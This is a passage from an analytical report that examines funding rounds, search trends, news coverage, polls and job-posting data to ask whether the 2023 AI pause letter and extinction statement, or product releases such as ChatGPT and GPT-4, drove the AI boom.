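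Other databases differ in what they count. Quartz's *VC funding of tech companies will contract further in 2023 and 2024* (2023) gives Crunchbase's figures for the first half of the year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses data from the research firm Quid, which include private equity as well as venture capital. The table compares the figures. Those from CB Insights for 2022 and for generative AI are calculated from the percentages it published.

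| Measure | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB Insights, last quarter of 2022 to first quarter of 2023 | $9.5 billion | $5.4 billion | −43% |
| The same, with Microsoft's $10 billion | $9.5 billion | $15.4 billion | +62% |
| Crunchbase, first half of 2022 to first half of 2023 | $29 billion | $25 billion | −14% |
| CB Insights, 2022 to 2023 | $47.2 billion | $42.5 billion | −10% |
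| Quid, 2022 to 2023 | $113.0 billion | $104.3 billion | −8% |
| CB Insights, generative AI only, 2022 to 2023 | $3.8 billion | $20.4 billion | +440% |

Both full-year totals for AI as a whole fell in 2023. The boom was in generative AI, where funding rose more than fivefold, or nearly threefold without Microsoft's $10 billion. Funding for all other AI companies fell by about half, slightly more than the 42% fall in venture funding generally. Investors evidently wanted the kind of technology behind ChatGPT, but this isn't evidence that the products rather than the warnings drove the boom, because the warnings were largely about the same technology.

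*AI is gobbling up a bigger slice* (Tech Brew, 2023) reports Crunchbase figures that put AI's share of American venture funding at 26% so far that year, compared with an average of 12% from 2018 to 2022. If the 2023 figure includes Microsoft's investment, removing that deal lowers the share to about 17%.

### The large rounds of 2023

The table lists the largest rounds for companies that develop their own AI models. Its last column gives any earlier step on public record.

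| Date | Developer and main investor | Amount | Earlier step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January | OpenAI (Microsoft) | $10 billion, reported | Negotiations from summer 2022 |
| 3 February | Anthropic (Google) | $400 million | Side agreement in October 2022 |
| 3 March | Character.AI (Andreessen Horowitz) | $150 million | None found |
| 9 March | Anthropic (Spark Capital) | $300 million | None found |
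| 14 March | Adept (General Catalyst, Spark Capital) | $350 million | None found |
| April–June | OpenAI | $300 million | None found |
| April–June | Cohere | $270 million | None found |
| April–June | Inflection AI | $1.3 billion | None found |
| 23 May | Anthropic (Spark Capital) | $450 million | Possibly the 9 March round |
| June | Mistral AI | Over $100 million | Founding about four weeks earlier |
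| 25 September | Anthropic (Amazon) | $4 billion | None found |
| 27 October | Anthropic (Google) | Up to $2 billion | Google already a shareholder |

CB Insights' first-quarter top ten includes four of these rounds (two for Anthropic and one each for Adept and Character.AI), worth $1.2 billion in total. If its dates are right, all four came at least two weeks before the press reported the pause letter. GPT-4's release is also an unlikely explanation, since the last round is dated the same day. With Microsoft's investment, developers had raised $11.2 billion by 14 March. The later rounds total roughly $8 billion, even counting money Google had promised but not yet paid.

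The later rounds could include an advocacy effect, but the dates are too vague to show one. Inflection raised its $1.3 billion by the end of June 2023. If the deal closed on 30 June and took between one and seven months, it began between 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, and 30 May 2023, when the extinction statement came out. No public account of when the talks began has turned up for Inflection, Cohere or Amazon.

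Mistral is the best candidate for a company whose investors were influenced by the pause letter, because it was founded and raised its first round after the letter came out. But Zwakman and colleagues note that its founders had worked at Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, so they already knew the technology well. They could also have planned the company and sounded out investors before founding it. The letter could have influenced Mistral's investors, but the timing alone is no reason to think it did.

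Amazon and Google had a commercial motive for backing Anthropic. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study from the US Federal Trade Commission, found that such deals required developers to spend much of the money on the investor's own cloud services. Google agreed to its October investment only weeks after Amazon's deal. According to *Anthropic Cultivates Alternatives*, Google paid $500 million up front and promised another $1.5 billion later, so a database that counts only completed payments would record a quarter of the total. Competition between cloud companies is enough to explain both deals, though a warning could still have made the market they were competing for look more valuable.

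### AI and other start-ups before the pause letter

The clearest comparison between AI and other companies comes from Carta, which keeps share records for start-ups. The comparison covers Series A rounds, usually a start-up's first big fundraising after its seed money. *It's been a tough year to raise VC* (Dowd, 2023) reports that AI companies on Carta raised $754 million in Series A rounds in the first quarter of 2023, up 58% on the previous quarter, while other companies raised just under $2.1 billion, down 54%.

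The quarter ended on 31 March, nine days after the date on the pause letter and two days after the press reported it. Hardly any of these rounds could have begun because of the letter or GPT-4. AI start-ups therefore pulled ahead of the rest without help from either 2023 warning, as the product explanation predicts. This is the best evidence in the funding records for a release effect, and it suggests that ChatGPT was the release responsible.

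The comparison covers only two quarters, and a single round could account for much of the rise. CB Insights lists Character.AI's $150 million round as a Series A. If Character.AI was among Carta's clients, the other AI companies raised about $604 million, and the increase without Character.AI was at most 27%.

AI's share of Series A money rose from 10% to 27%. Because other companies raised less, AI's share would have reached about 19% even if AI companies had raised no more than in the previous quarter. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and higher interest rates may have contributed to the fall in other companies' funding.

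Money moving between the groups exaggerates the contrast further. Suppose that, without the new enthusiasm for AI, funding for both groups would have fallen by the same percentage. If no money moved between them, funding for AI start-ups would have fallen by 54% to about $220 million, so the enthusiasm brought them an extra $535 million. If every extra dollar would otherwise have gone to a non-AI start-up, the enthusiasm also caused part of the other group's decline. Funding for both groups would then have fallen by 43%, and AI start-ups gained about $485 million.

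The simple comparison thus overstates AI's gain by about a tenth at most. The error is small because other start-ups had raised almost ten times as much as AI start-ups in the previous quarter, so losing a few hundred million dollars barely changed their growth rate. Where the money came from matters more for total investment. If it all came from other start-ups, AI companies gained $485 million but total start-up investment didn't rise.

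Companies can also move between the groups by changing how they describe themselves. Dowd's example is AptEdge, a customer service software company founded in 2019 that began to rely heavily on generative AI only after ChatGPT's launch. Its chief executive, Aakrit Prasad, said investors didn't want to meet companies without generative AI. Crunchbase's news editor told Tech Brew that some firms may have played up AI they were already using in the background. If $100 million of Carta's AI total came from companies that would have counted as non-AI a quarter earlier, the true increase was 37% rather than 58%.

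### Reasons investors gave

Dowd's article came out in late July, after both warnings, but none of the three people he quotes mentions them. Jeff Laretto, a lawyer for technology companies, described a "wonder effect" from the new tools and compared it to the excitement over Facebook's platform in 2008. He said investors expected nearly all AI start-ups to fail and a few to become enormous, so they were investing in many. Jon Turow, a venture investor, saw a huge market for the underlying technology and an almost unlimited one for applications. Prasad said his investors had wanted to see generative AI in the product.

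Laretto called the speed of development "pretty alarming", but he was marvelling at how much three people could build in three weeks. Zwakman and colleagues also credit ChatGPT's release with the surge in interest. These are opinions, and an investor might have got the idea that AI was powerful from the warnings and forgotten the source.

Microsoft's internal documents are better evidence, because executives were explaining the decision to each other and not to the press. These documents show that they were thinking about competition and profit. In 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that he was very worried about how far the company had fallen behind Google. A similar fear appears in the 2022 email comparing Microsoft to IBM. In January 2023, a memo to the board projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion.

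In 2017, OpenAI asked Microsoft for computing power to train a system to beat the best human players of the video game *Dota 2*, and Microsoft refused because of the cost. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, later wrote in one of the emails that he suspected the project was meant to show how AI could "crush humans", as part of Musk's effort to make people worry about the technology. He had suggested working on AI that extended human abilities instead. At least in this case, a project that may have been meant as a warning didn't attract funding from Microsoft.

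Musk's side chose these documents to support his lawsuit, so they may leave out other motives. They also can't show how investors who decided later in 2023 reacted to the warnings.

### Did funding rise after the warnings?

Monthly figures would be the most useful, but AI Impacts' series stops on 28 March 2023, the day before the press reported the pause letter. CB Insights' deal counts are quarterly. Their one advantage over funding totals is that Microsoft's $10 billion investment counts as only one deal.

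The number of AI deals fell every quarter from 883 in the first quarter of 2022 to 806, 722, 622 and then 554 in the first quarter of 2023. A straight line fitted to these figures falls by 84 deals a quarter and predicts about 1,140 deals for the rest of 2023. CB Insights' full-year count of 2,500 implies that there were about 1,950 in that period. An interrupted time series analysis would therefore show around 800 extra deals after the first quarter, and a careless researcher might credit them to the pause letter.

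The prediction isn't believable, though, because the same line would put AI deals at zero by the end of 2024. Deals had been falling from a peak of 972 in the third quarter of 2021, when venture capital of all kinds was booming, and such a fall has to slow eventually. GPT-4 also came out in the same quarter as the letter, so the 800 deals could equally be due to GPT-4 or to a delayed effect of ChatGPT.

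The last three quarters of 2023 also averaged more deals than the first, about 650 compared with 554, a rise of 17%. But CB Insights counted those 554 deals soon after the quarter ended, before late reports came in. If it later raised that count by 13%, the first quarter would match the average for the rest of the year. Such a revision is plausible because it falls within the range that Hathaway found. CB Insights also seems to have raised its 2022 count by 8% between its two reports, from 3,033 deals to about 3,290.

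The deal counts therefore show no clear sign that the warnings increased funding, and no sharp drop that would suggest they frightened investors off. Late reporting could easily hide an effect of 10% in either direction.

### Growth since 2023

AI funding grew much faster after 2023. In Quid's data, private investment rose from $104 billion in 2023 to $151 billion in 2024 and $345 billion in 2025. Individual deals have also become very large. Anthropic (2026) reported raising $65 billion in one round, more than CB Insights counted for all AI companies worldwide in 2023.

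We can learn very little about the effect of the 2023 warnings from this growth. Investors in 2025 could look at more capable models and at AI companies whose revenue was growing at historically fast rates, according to Stanford HAI. They had also heard two more years of warnings. Even a lasting effect from 2023 would be impossible to separate from these later influences. If the pause letter had permanently raised AI investment by 5%, the amount it added would have grown from about $5 billion in 2023 to $16 billion in 2025, but only because other causes had more than tripled the market.

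Total AI funding fell in 2023 and rose sharply afterwards. The warnings could explain this pattern if they took a year or two to influence investors, but with a delay that long, GPT-4, Llama 2, Nvidia's sales forecast or almost any other AI news of 2023 could explain it just as well.

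## What search, news and opinion data show

People often search the web within hours of hearing news, so search records don't have the long, uncertain delays of funding deals. They are therefore the best record from 2023 for comparing GPT-4 and the pause letter day by day. Most researchers use Google Trends, a free tool that shows how the popularity of a search changes over time, not how many searches people made. The way Google produces these figures can create a false effect or hide a real one.

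### How Google makes the numbers

Google samples the billions of searches it handles each day and works out what share were for a given term. It scales the results so that the highest share in the chosen period equals 100. A term that very few people searched for gets a 0.

Because Google sets the busiest week to 100, that week changes the apparent size of every other movement. Suppose the pause letter doubled searches for "OpenAI" from 10 units to 20. If a researcher downloads January to May and the busiest week reaches 40 units, the index rises from 25 to 50. If the download runs to December and the busiest week reaches 200 units, the index rises only from 5 to 10. In Statista's *Interest in OpenAI on Google searches from September 2022 to June 2024*, searches surged around April 2023 but peaked in the week ending 19 November, when the board dismissed Altman. That later peak would shrink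 any effect of the pause letter measured in index points. *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies* explains that researchers must also request two terms together to compare them, so that Google scales both to the same peak.

Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025) report in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* that Google also draws a new sample every day at midnight UTC, so the same request can return different numbers the next day. In *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, Medeiros and Pires (2021) downloaded the same ten years of searches for "GDP Growth" several times and found correlations between downloads of 0.50 to 0.66. Correlations between averages of seven downloads were higher, at 0.92 for Brazil and 0.95 for the United States.

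Sampling error is proportionally larger for rare search terms. If the sample contains 2,500 searches for "ChatGPT" on a normal day, chance typically moves that number by about 50, or 2%. If it contains 25 searches for "AI extinction", chance typically moves that number by about 5, or 20%. A 15% jump would therefore stand out in searches for "ChatGPT" but not in searches for "AI extinction". Google also adds random noise to protect privacy, which can produce false spikes in rare terms. As a result, it is easier to detect the effect of a release on product searches than the effect of advocacy on risk searches, even if both raise searches by the same percentage.

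Researchers can choose between a *search term*, which matches the words people typed, and a *topic*, which groups different spellings, languages and related searches. Topics help with ambiguous words such as "AGI", which also means "adjusted gross income" on American tax returns. This ambiguity matters here because GPT-4 and the pause letter both came out in tax season. But topics aren't always available. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) could track ChatGPT as a software topic only from 18 June 2023, after both warnings.

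Google has also changed how it collects the data. Myburgh (2022), in *Infodemiologists Beware*, compared data downloaded from a related Google service before and after an update in July 2022. The typical correlation between the two downloads was about 0.96 for 2019 to 2021 but 0.26 for early 2022, because Google had revised the figures from 1 January 2022 onwards, mostly upwards. If the same change affected Google Trends, as Djorno and colleagues believe, researchers comparing 2023 with 2021 could mistake part of the revision for growing interest in AI.

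Google's charts use UTC for periods of 30 days or more. Yudkowsky's article appeared at 22:01 UTC (18:01 in New York) on 29 March, so most searches it prompted would count towards 30 March.

Some evidence suggests that Google's index tracks real behaviour. *The Emerging Generative Artificial Intelligence Divide in the United States* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.86 between the index for ChatGPT and Bing's search data across American states. This supports using the index to compare places, but not necessarily to compare one day with the next.

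### An unexplained jump in 2025

Searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025, according to Google Trends. They stayed high for about eight weeks, then dropped on 2 August to their earlier trend of steady growth. One suggested cause was a European Commission consultation on rules for high-risk AI. But the Commission launched it on 6 June, a day after the jump, and it was apparently meant to last only six weeks.

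Public interest usually fades gradually, so the sudden drop looks more like a change in Google's data or the end of a burst of automated searching. Google removes most automated searches but sometimes leaves them in so that the people responsible don't learn they were detected. *Correcting the Signal*, a post by TickerTrends, which sells search data, describes another false signal, in which searches for unrelated brands and technologies surged together in mid-October.

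If a famous scientist had published a warning on 5 June 2025, an interrupted time series would have shown a large, immediate effect that lasted for weeks. Checking unrelated search terms would reveal a fault across all of Google Trends, but not one limited to AI searches.

### "Is ChatGPT safe?"

On 30 March 2023, the morning after the press reported the pause letter, London Loves Business' *"Is ChatGPT Safe?" Google searches up 614%* (2023) described a surge in worldwide searches for that question. The article mentions neither the letter nor Musk, its most famous signatory. The figure came from Cryptomaniaks.com, a cryptocurrency education site. International Accounting Bulletin printed the same wording, so both outlets probably used a press release. No original has turned up on Cryptomaniaks' site.

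Cryptomaniaks measured the rise in searches from 16 March, two days after GPT-4's release. That period leaves out the first reaction to GPT-4 but includes any delayed reaction, as well as Bard's opening to the public on 21 March. Without daily figures, nobody can tell whether searches jumped on 29 March or had been climbing for days.

The percentage is also less precise than it looks. Cryptomaniaks may have calculated it from an index that rose from 14 to its peak of 100, an increase of 614%. If so, a starting value of 12 would have given 733%, and 16 would have given 525%. Sampling could easily shift the index for a fairly rare phrase by two points. Repeating the request now wouldn't confirm the original figure, because Google Trends uses one dataset for the past week and another for older searches (Rogers, 2021, *15 tips for getting the most out of Google Trends*). People who ask whether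 ChatGPT is safe may also be worried about their passwords or their children rather than human extinction.

### Searches for AI products came first

Interest in AI products was already very high before either warning. Datos' *Over 840 Million Searches for “ChatGPT” In January* estimates searches on Google and Bing in January 2023. Its headline also gives an increase of two million percent in two months, mostly because hardly anyone had typed the word before the launch. In February, Stewart (2023) found in *How popular is ChatGPT?* that ChatGPT was more popular than Taylor Swift. Bao and colleagues found that searches for rival chatbots began to rise in the week of 5 February, when Google announced Bard.

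The product explanation predicts this order, with product names rising first. But these early figures can't show whether the warnings later increased general interest in AI. To find out, a researcher could compare daily searches for AI risk, AGI, ChatGPT, AI jobs and AI shares before and after each warning. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Weekly figures would be better than monthly ones because they would separate GPT-4's release, Bard's public opening and the first press reports of the letter. Google's weeks start on Sunday, so these events fall in three successive weeks. But the week of the press reports also includes Yudkowsky's article and Italy's announcement that it would block ChatGPT.

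*Coupled-NeuralHP* includes a placebo test on monthly searches, though only for 2022. It treats each month in turn as a possible turning point and measures how much better its model fits the data on AI patents and searches when fitted separately before and after that month, instead of once to the whole period. Four of the months contained AI milestones, and the other eight served as placebos. The fit improved most for February, a placebo month, and the month of ChatGPT's launch ranked 11th out of 12. However, ChatGPT's launch ranked first for the size of the change in the estimated link between patents and searches. Neither measure shows how far searches jumped. Because its results for ChatGPT are so mixed, the method is unlikely to detect the effect of an open letter.

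### Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, investigated a different complaint about the warnings, that talk of extinction distracted people from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions. He noticed that people confidently asserted or denied this without looking at the evidence. He disclosed that he was closer to the people worried about extinction.

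His search data began on 1 January 2022, so they don't span Google's change of method. He assumed that general interest in AI affects both interest in extinction risk and interest in present harms, and that interest in extinction risk can also affect interest in present harms. He also assumed that the other causes of these three kinds of interest are independent of one another. If these assumptions are right, holding general interest constant reveals the effect of interest in extinction risk on interest in present harms.

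The table gives his estimates in standard deviations, a measure of how much each series normally varies. An increase of 0.3 would move a topic from its middle level to about its 62nd percentile. The last column compares searches after extinction risk gained attention in spring 2023 with searches from ChatGPT's launch until then.

| Searches for | Effect of interest in extinction risk | 95% interval | Change after spring 2023 |
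|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | 0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | 0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | 1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | 1.3 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 0.1 | −0.16 to 0.30 | −0.5 |
| Emily Bender | 0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Joy Buolamwini | −0.1 | −0.24 to 0.13 | 0.3 |
| Timnit Gebru | 0.2 | −0.04 to 0.37 | 0.1 |
| Deborah Raji | −0.1 | −0.38 to 0.10 | 0.3 |
| Meredith Whittaker | 0.1 | −0.06 to 0.35 | 0.6 |
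| Ada Lovelace Institute | −0.1 | −0.36 to 0.13 | 0.3 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 | −0.13 to 0.29 | 0.9 |
| Alan Turing Institute | 0.0 | −0.26 to 0.17 | −0.2 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | 0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | 0.3 |
| Partnership on AI | −0.1 | −0.30 to 0.03 | 1.0 |

Ten of the 14 intervals include zero. The clearest negative estimate is for copyright, at −0.3, but Grunewald noted that copyright covers far more than AI. Searches for copyright also rose by 1.3 standard deviations after the spring, so other causes must have outweighed any attention it lost to extinction risk. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, gained 0.3. Bender gained the most, perhaps because journalists covering the warnings quoted her criticism of them.

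Grunewald called the evidence weak and wrote that his causal model was not accurate because it probably left out other influences. As a check, he estimated the effect on searches for people known for AI safety work, where it should be positive. The estimates were positive for Stuart Russell (0.3), Max Tegmark (0.2), Nick Bostrom (0.1) and Yudkowsky (0.1), but negative for Paul Christiano (−0.1).

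He also looked at Twitter followings and grants. Several critics of the warnings, including Bender, suddenly gained Twitter followers around that time. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million to the Distributed AI Research Institute, both of which work on present harms. He concluded that there was some reason to think attention to extinction risk had not so far crowded out attention to present harms. Interest in extinction risk had fallen back after the spring.

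None of this tests whether the warnings drew people into building AGI. Even if Grunewald had added searches for AI jobs or AI shares to his model, it would probably have missed an effect of advocacy. If warnings fed the boom, interest in extinction risk must have raised general interest in AI, but his model only allows for an effect in the opposite direction.

For example, suppose the pause letter raises general interest by 5 units and each unit brings 2 more searches for AI shares, so the letter adds 10 searches. A model that holds general interest constant will show no effect from the letter. But now suppose the model leaves out general interest, and GPT-4 raised that interest by 40 units and also led people to read about extinction. The model's estimate of the effect of interest in extinction could then include some of the 80 searches that GPT-4 brought.

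### How news coverage changed

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 popular English-language news sites, published between six months before ChatGPT's launch and six months after. The average rose from 132 articles a month before the launch to 842 after it. That is a little over sixfold, although they call it tenfold in the abstract. Part of the rise may be artificial, because they found the articles through Google, which may favour newer ones.

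They also used software to label the situations described in sentences about AI. After ChatGPT's launch, the share of labels for warnings tripled, and the share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. But the post-launch data run to 31 May 2023 and cover both warnings, so some of the increase presumably comes from reports about them.

These figures give a rough limit on how much of the new coverage was directly about the warnings. Articles with danger-related language rose from about 50 a month to 377, while articles without it rose from about 82 to 465, so more than half of the extra articles had no such language. An article about the pause letter or the extinction statement would almost certainly use such language, so most of the extra articles probably weren't about either one. The warnings may still have made editors more willing to run other stories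 about AI.

New model releases can also increase coverage of danger. In a sample of danger-related sentences that the researchers read, the share presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two-thirds. Much of the increase came from stories about misuse such as fraud, which chatbots had made easier. Mentions of vague threats from AI also became more common.

The timing of the early growth in news coverage suggests that product launches drove it more than warnings did. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) reports a sharp rise in headlines from December 2022 to March 2023 and attributes it to the launches of AI products. Only the last three days of that period came after the press began reporting the letter.

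Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, counted 24,827 articles by week. Coverage of companies' technology spiked in the two weeks from 12 February, which they linked to Bard and the new Bing. Coverage of regulation and security surged in the week of 7 May, which they linked to a White House meeting with technology executives. Neither surge coincides with the pause letter or the extinction statement. But the researchers looked for explanations after seeing the peaks, and there was so much AI news in 2023 that they could have found an explanation for almost any peak. Hinton's departure from Google, reported on 1 May, could also explain the May surge.

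*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) studied 74 opinion articles about AI in Swedish newspapers. The number of articles rose from January 2023, before either warning, and most articles about risk dealt with immediate problems. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language news from 27 countries and ranked existential risk fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risk. Its articles run from January 2022 to October 2024, so the total could hide a brief burst of attention in spring 2023.

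### What polls can add

Polls can show whether people agreed with the warnings. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters polled by YouGov agreed with the extinction statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But the statement was published only on 30 May, so there is no earlier poll with the same wording to show whether opinion had changed. Polls of other groups can't replace one, because levels of agreement may differ between groups. When a student association polled 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, only about 40% agreed with the same statement.

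Agreement with the statement also measures concern about risk, so it doesn't show whether anyone became more willing to invest in AI or work on it. A question about how much people have heard about AI comes closer to measuring general interest. *Coupled-NeuralHP* compares its search index with answers to such a question in three Pew Research Center surveys and reports a correlation of 0.57. With only three surveys, though, two unrelated series would give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 60% of the time.

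Repeated polls can measure change, but they can't separate the effects of events that fall between the same two polls. The table shows which events would fall within different gaps between polls.

| First poll ends | Second poll begins | Main releases in the gap | Warnings in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2022 | Early March 2023 | New Bing | Neither |
| Early March 2023 | Early April 2023 | GPT-4, Claude, public opening of Bard | Pause letter |
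| 28 March 2023 | Early April 2023 | None | Pause letter |
| Early April 2023 | Early June 2023 | ChatGPT's iPhone app | Extinction statement |
| 29 May 2023 | Early June 2023 | None | Extinction statement |
| Early March 2023 | Early July 2023 | GPT-4 and several others | Both |

Only the third and fifth gaps contain a warning without a major release. Both are so short that opinion might not have had time to change, and people could still have been reacting to GPT-4. With agreement near 70%, two polls of about 1,000 people each would need to differ by about 4 percentage points for the change to be statistically significant. A warning that changed the minds of 2% of US adults, about five million people, would therefore be very hard to detect.

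## What hiring records show

The main public record of whom companies wanted to hire is online job advertisements, which analysts collect by the million and search for words connected with AI. These advertisements are a good guide to what ordinary employers wanted, but a much worse one for the few laboratories that build the most advanced models, which matter most to the argument about 2023.

### What a job posting measures

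Most published figures come from Lightcast, a labour-market data company. It has analysed hundreds of millions of postings from over 51,000 websites since 2010, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) explains that Lightcast counts a posting as an AI job if it asks for at least one AI-related skill, and that it updates its list of skills every year. The job site Indeed uses a similar method on its own postings. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Indeed AI Jobs Tracker* (2023) describes a broad list of AI keywords and a narrower one for generative AI, with terms such as "Large Language Models" and "Chat GPT". A posting for an engineer to train a new model can therefore count the same as one for a marketing assistant to write emails with ChatGPT.

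A job posting shows that an employer wants to hire, but it usually appears some time after the decision. If a manager decides in April to hire an AI specialist, gets the budget in May, advertises in June and sees the new employee start in September, the posting appears two months after the decision and the company's headcount rises five months after it. Postings lag even further behind the use of AI. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), a report based on Lightcast's data, points out that millions of people use AI in jobs whose descriptions never mentioned it. A researcher whom a laboratory recruits privately may never appear in the data.

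### Fewer AI jobs, more generative AI jobs

AI's share of American job postings fell in 2023, while postings that mentioned generative AI multiplied. The table combines the figures above with those from Kariuki (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, and Indeed Hiring Lab (2024).

| Share of US postings | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Lightcast, published in 2024 | 2.0% | 1.6% | – |
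| AI, Lightcast, published in 2025 | – | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| AI, Indeed | 3.3% (March) | 1.64% (June) | 2.0% (February) |
| Generative AI, Lightcast | Under 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.22% |
| Generative AI, Indeed | Near zero | 0.003% (January), 0.05% (August) | 0.11% (February) |

Both trends are possible because generative AI was still a tiny part of the total. In Lightcast's data, its share rose by about 0.05 percentage points in 2023, while the share for AI as a whole fell by 0.4. The share for every other group of AI skills that Lightcast tracks also fell.

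The technology slump explains most of the fall. Suppose employers advertise 10,000 software jobs and 90,000 other jobs, and that 20% of the software jobs and 0.5% of the others mention AI. Then 2.45% of all the jobs mention AI. If the number of software jobs halves and nothing else changes, that share drops to 1.5%, although no employer has lost interest in AI. Something like this happened in 2022 and 2023. By August 2023, software postings on Indeed were 65% below their early-2022 peak, and postings in mathematics, which includes data science, were 56% below theirs.

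A few large employers also had a big influence on the number of AI job postings. *What Happens When AI Job Postings Go Down?* (Hatton, 2024) reports Lightcast's explanation that companies such as Amazon and Deloitte cut back their job advertising. Amazon also advertised relatively more jobs for drivers and packers and fewer for software developers. According to Indeed's *Beyond the Headlines*, 1% of companies account for 90% of AI-related postings, so a hiring freeze at a handful of firms can look like a national loss of interest.

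The size of the fall is uncertain too. Lightcast changed its method and its list of skills in 2023 and has since revised older figures. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) puts AI's share at 2.5%, up 72% from 2022, which implies a 2022 share of about 1.5% rather than the 2.0% first published. On the revised figures, the drop in 2023 may have been quite small. Atlanta Fed's *Recent Trends in Demand for AI Skills* (2024) also describes it as slight.

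By contrast, LinkedIn's data on members starting new jobs, published in Stanford HAI's report, show that American AI hiring grew 5.7% relative to overall hiring in 2023. Companies may have kept recruiting AI specialists while cutting other staff. But the LinkedIn figure averages twelve months of changes, so it can't show whether hiring changed in April or June.

### The low point in June 2023

AI's share of postings on Indeed fell by about 0.11 percentage points a month from March 2022 until June 2023, when it stopped falling just after the extinction statement. Extending that trend gives a share of 0.75% for February 2024, when the actual share was 2%. But the extended trend reaches zero by September 2024, so it is no more believable as a counterfactual than the one for AI deals. Attributing the 1.25-point difference to the statement would be a careless use of interrupted time series analysis.

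In a later analysis, Indeed Hiring Lab credits the reversal to ChatGPT and other language models. That is plausible because hiring responds slowly, but the reversal came about seven months after ChatGPT's release, so GPT-4 and the pause letter could also have contributed. The early recovery was also weaker than AI's share of postings suggests. From June 2023 to February 2024, the share of software postings that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 22%, but total software postings fell 11%, so the number of AI software postings rose by only about 3%.

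Postings for generative AI jobs show more clearly when demand began. They were rising from the start of 2023, before either warning, as we would expect if new products drove the boom. Employers had noticed ChatGPT by then. Eisfeldt and colleagues found that the share of companies mentioning generative AI in their quarterly calls with investors rose from less than 5% before ChatGPT's launch to 27% in the first quarter after it.

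Whether demand sped up after the pause letter depends on how one measures it. Indeed's figures put the share at 0.05% at the end of August 2023, a fivefold rise in four months, which implies about 0.01% at the end of April. The share therefore rose 0.007 percentage points between January and April and 0.04 points in the next four months, which looks like a sharp acceleration. In percentage terms, it grew about 50% a month from May to August, compared with 35% a month from January to April if the January figure is from the start of that month, or 49% if it is from the end. So there may have been no acceleration, and if there was one, GPT-4 could explain it as well as the letter.

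No study seems to have dated a change in demand for AI workers to a particular model release, or to either warning.

### Jobs that ChatGPT could do

The closest evidence comes from Eisfeldt and colleagues, who studied a different group, workers whose tasks ChatGPT might take over. They counted monthly Lightcast job postings for 777 occupations from January 2019 to August 2023 and compared occupations more and less exposed to ChatGPT, before and after its launch. An occupation one standard deviation more exposed had about 8% fewer postings after the launch, relative to the others. One standard deviation means that such tools could speed up about 21 percentage points more of an occupation's work.

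The drop was larger in occupations where ChatGPT could help with core tasks, such as proofreading for a proofreader, than in those where it could help only with side tasks, as one would expect if employers were replacing labour. IBM, for example, announced on 1 May 2023 that it would stop hiring for 7,800 jobs that AI could replace.

Technology companies were shrinking at the time, and they employ many exposed workers, so the researchers also compared occupations within the same company in the same month. The result was similar, so it can't be explained by exposed jobs happening to be in struggling companies. But companies of all kinds may still have hired too many programmers in 2021 and cut back on them first. In a 2025 analysis, Indeed Hiring Lab found that nearly half of the net fall in technology postings since their peak came before ChatGPT's launch.

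The study also dates the fall only loosely, because it treats December 2022 to August 2023 as a single period. Five of those nine months came after the press reported the pause letter. An average fall of 8% could mean a steady 8% from December, or no change until the end of March and a fall of about 14% after that. There is little reason for an open letter about future systems to make companies advertise for fewer proofreaders, so ChatGPT's release is a much more likely cause. But this is an effect on the *use* of AI. A company that stops hiring proofreaders because of ChatGPT isn't building a larger model, though its subscription fees may help OpenAI build one.

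### Building AI, using it and making it safe

The claim that warnings sped up AI is mainly about the very few people who build advanced models. We found no monthly counts of staff or applicants at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, 745 employees signed a letter threatening to resign, which gives a rough minimum for its staff size at the time.

The state totals in Stanford HAI's report imply about 460,000 AI job postings in the United States in 2023. If the warnings had doubled the number of jobs the leading laboratories advertised that year from, say, 1,000 to 2,000, the extra jobs would have been about 0.2% of all AI postings, too few to notice in the national figures.

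Hiring for safety work is easier to follow because some training programmes publish participant numbers. The largest series comes from MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. MATS reports 31 participants in summer 2022 (*Summer 2022*), 63 in winter 2023–24 (*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*) and 98 in summer 2025 (*Summer 2025*).

These numbers reflect the supply of training places more than the demand for them. MATS could have filled far more places in 2023–24, when 429 people applied, but it lacked money and mentors. It made room for about 18 of the 63 by cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour. If a warning had brought in 200 more applicants, the programme would have trained the same number of people, though perhaps better ones.

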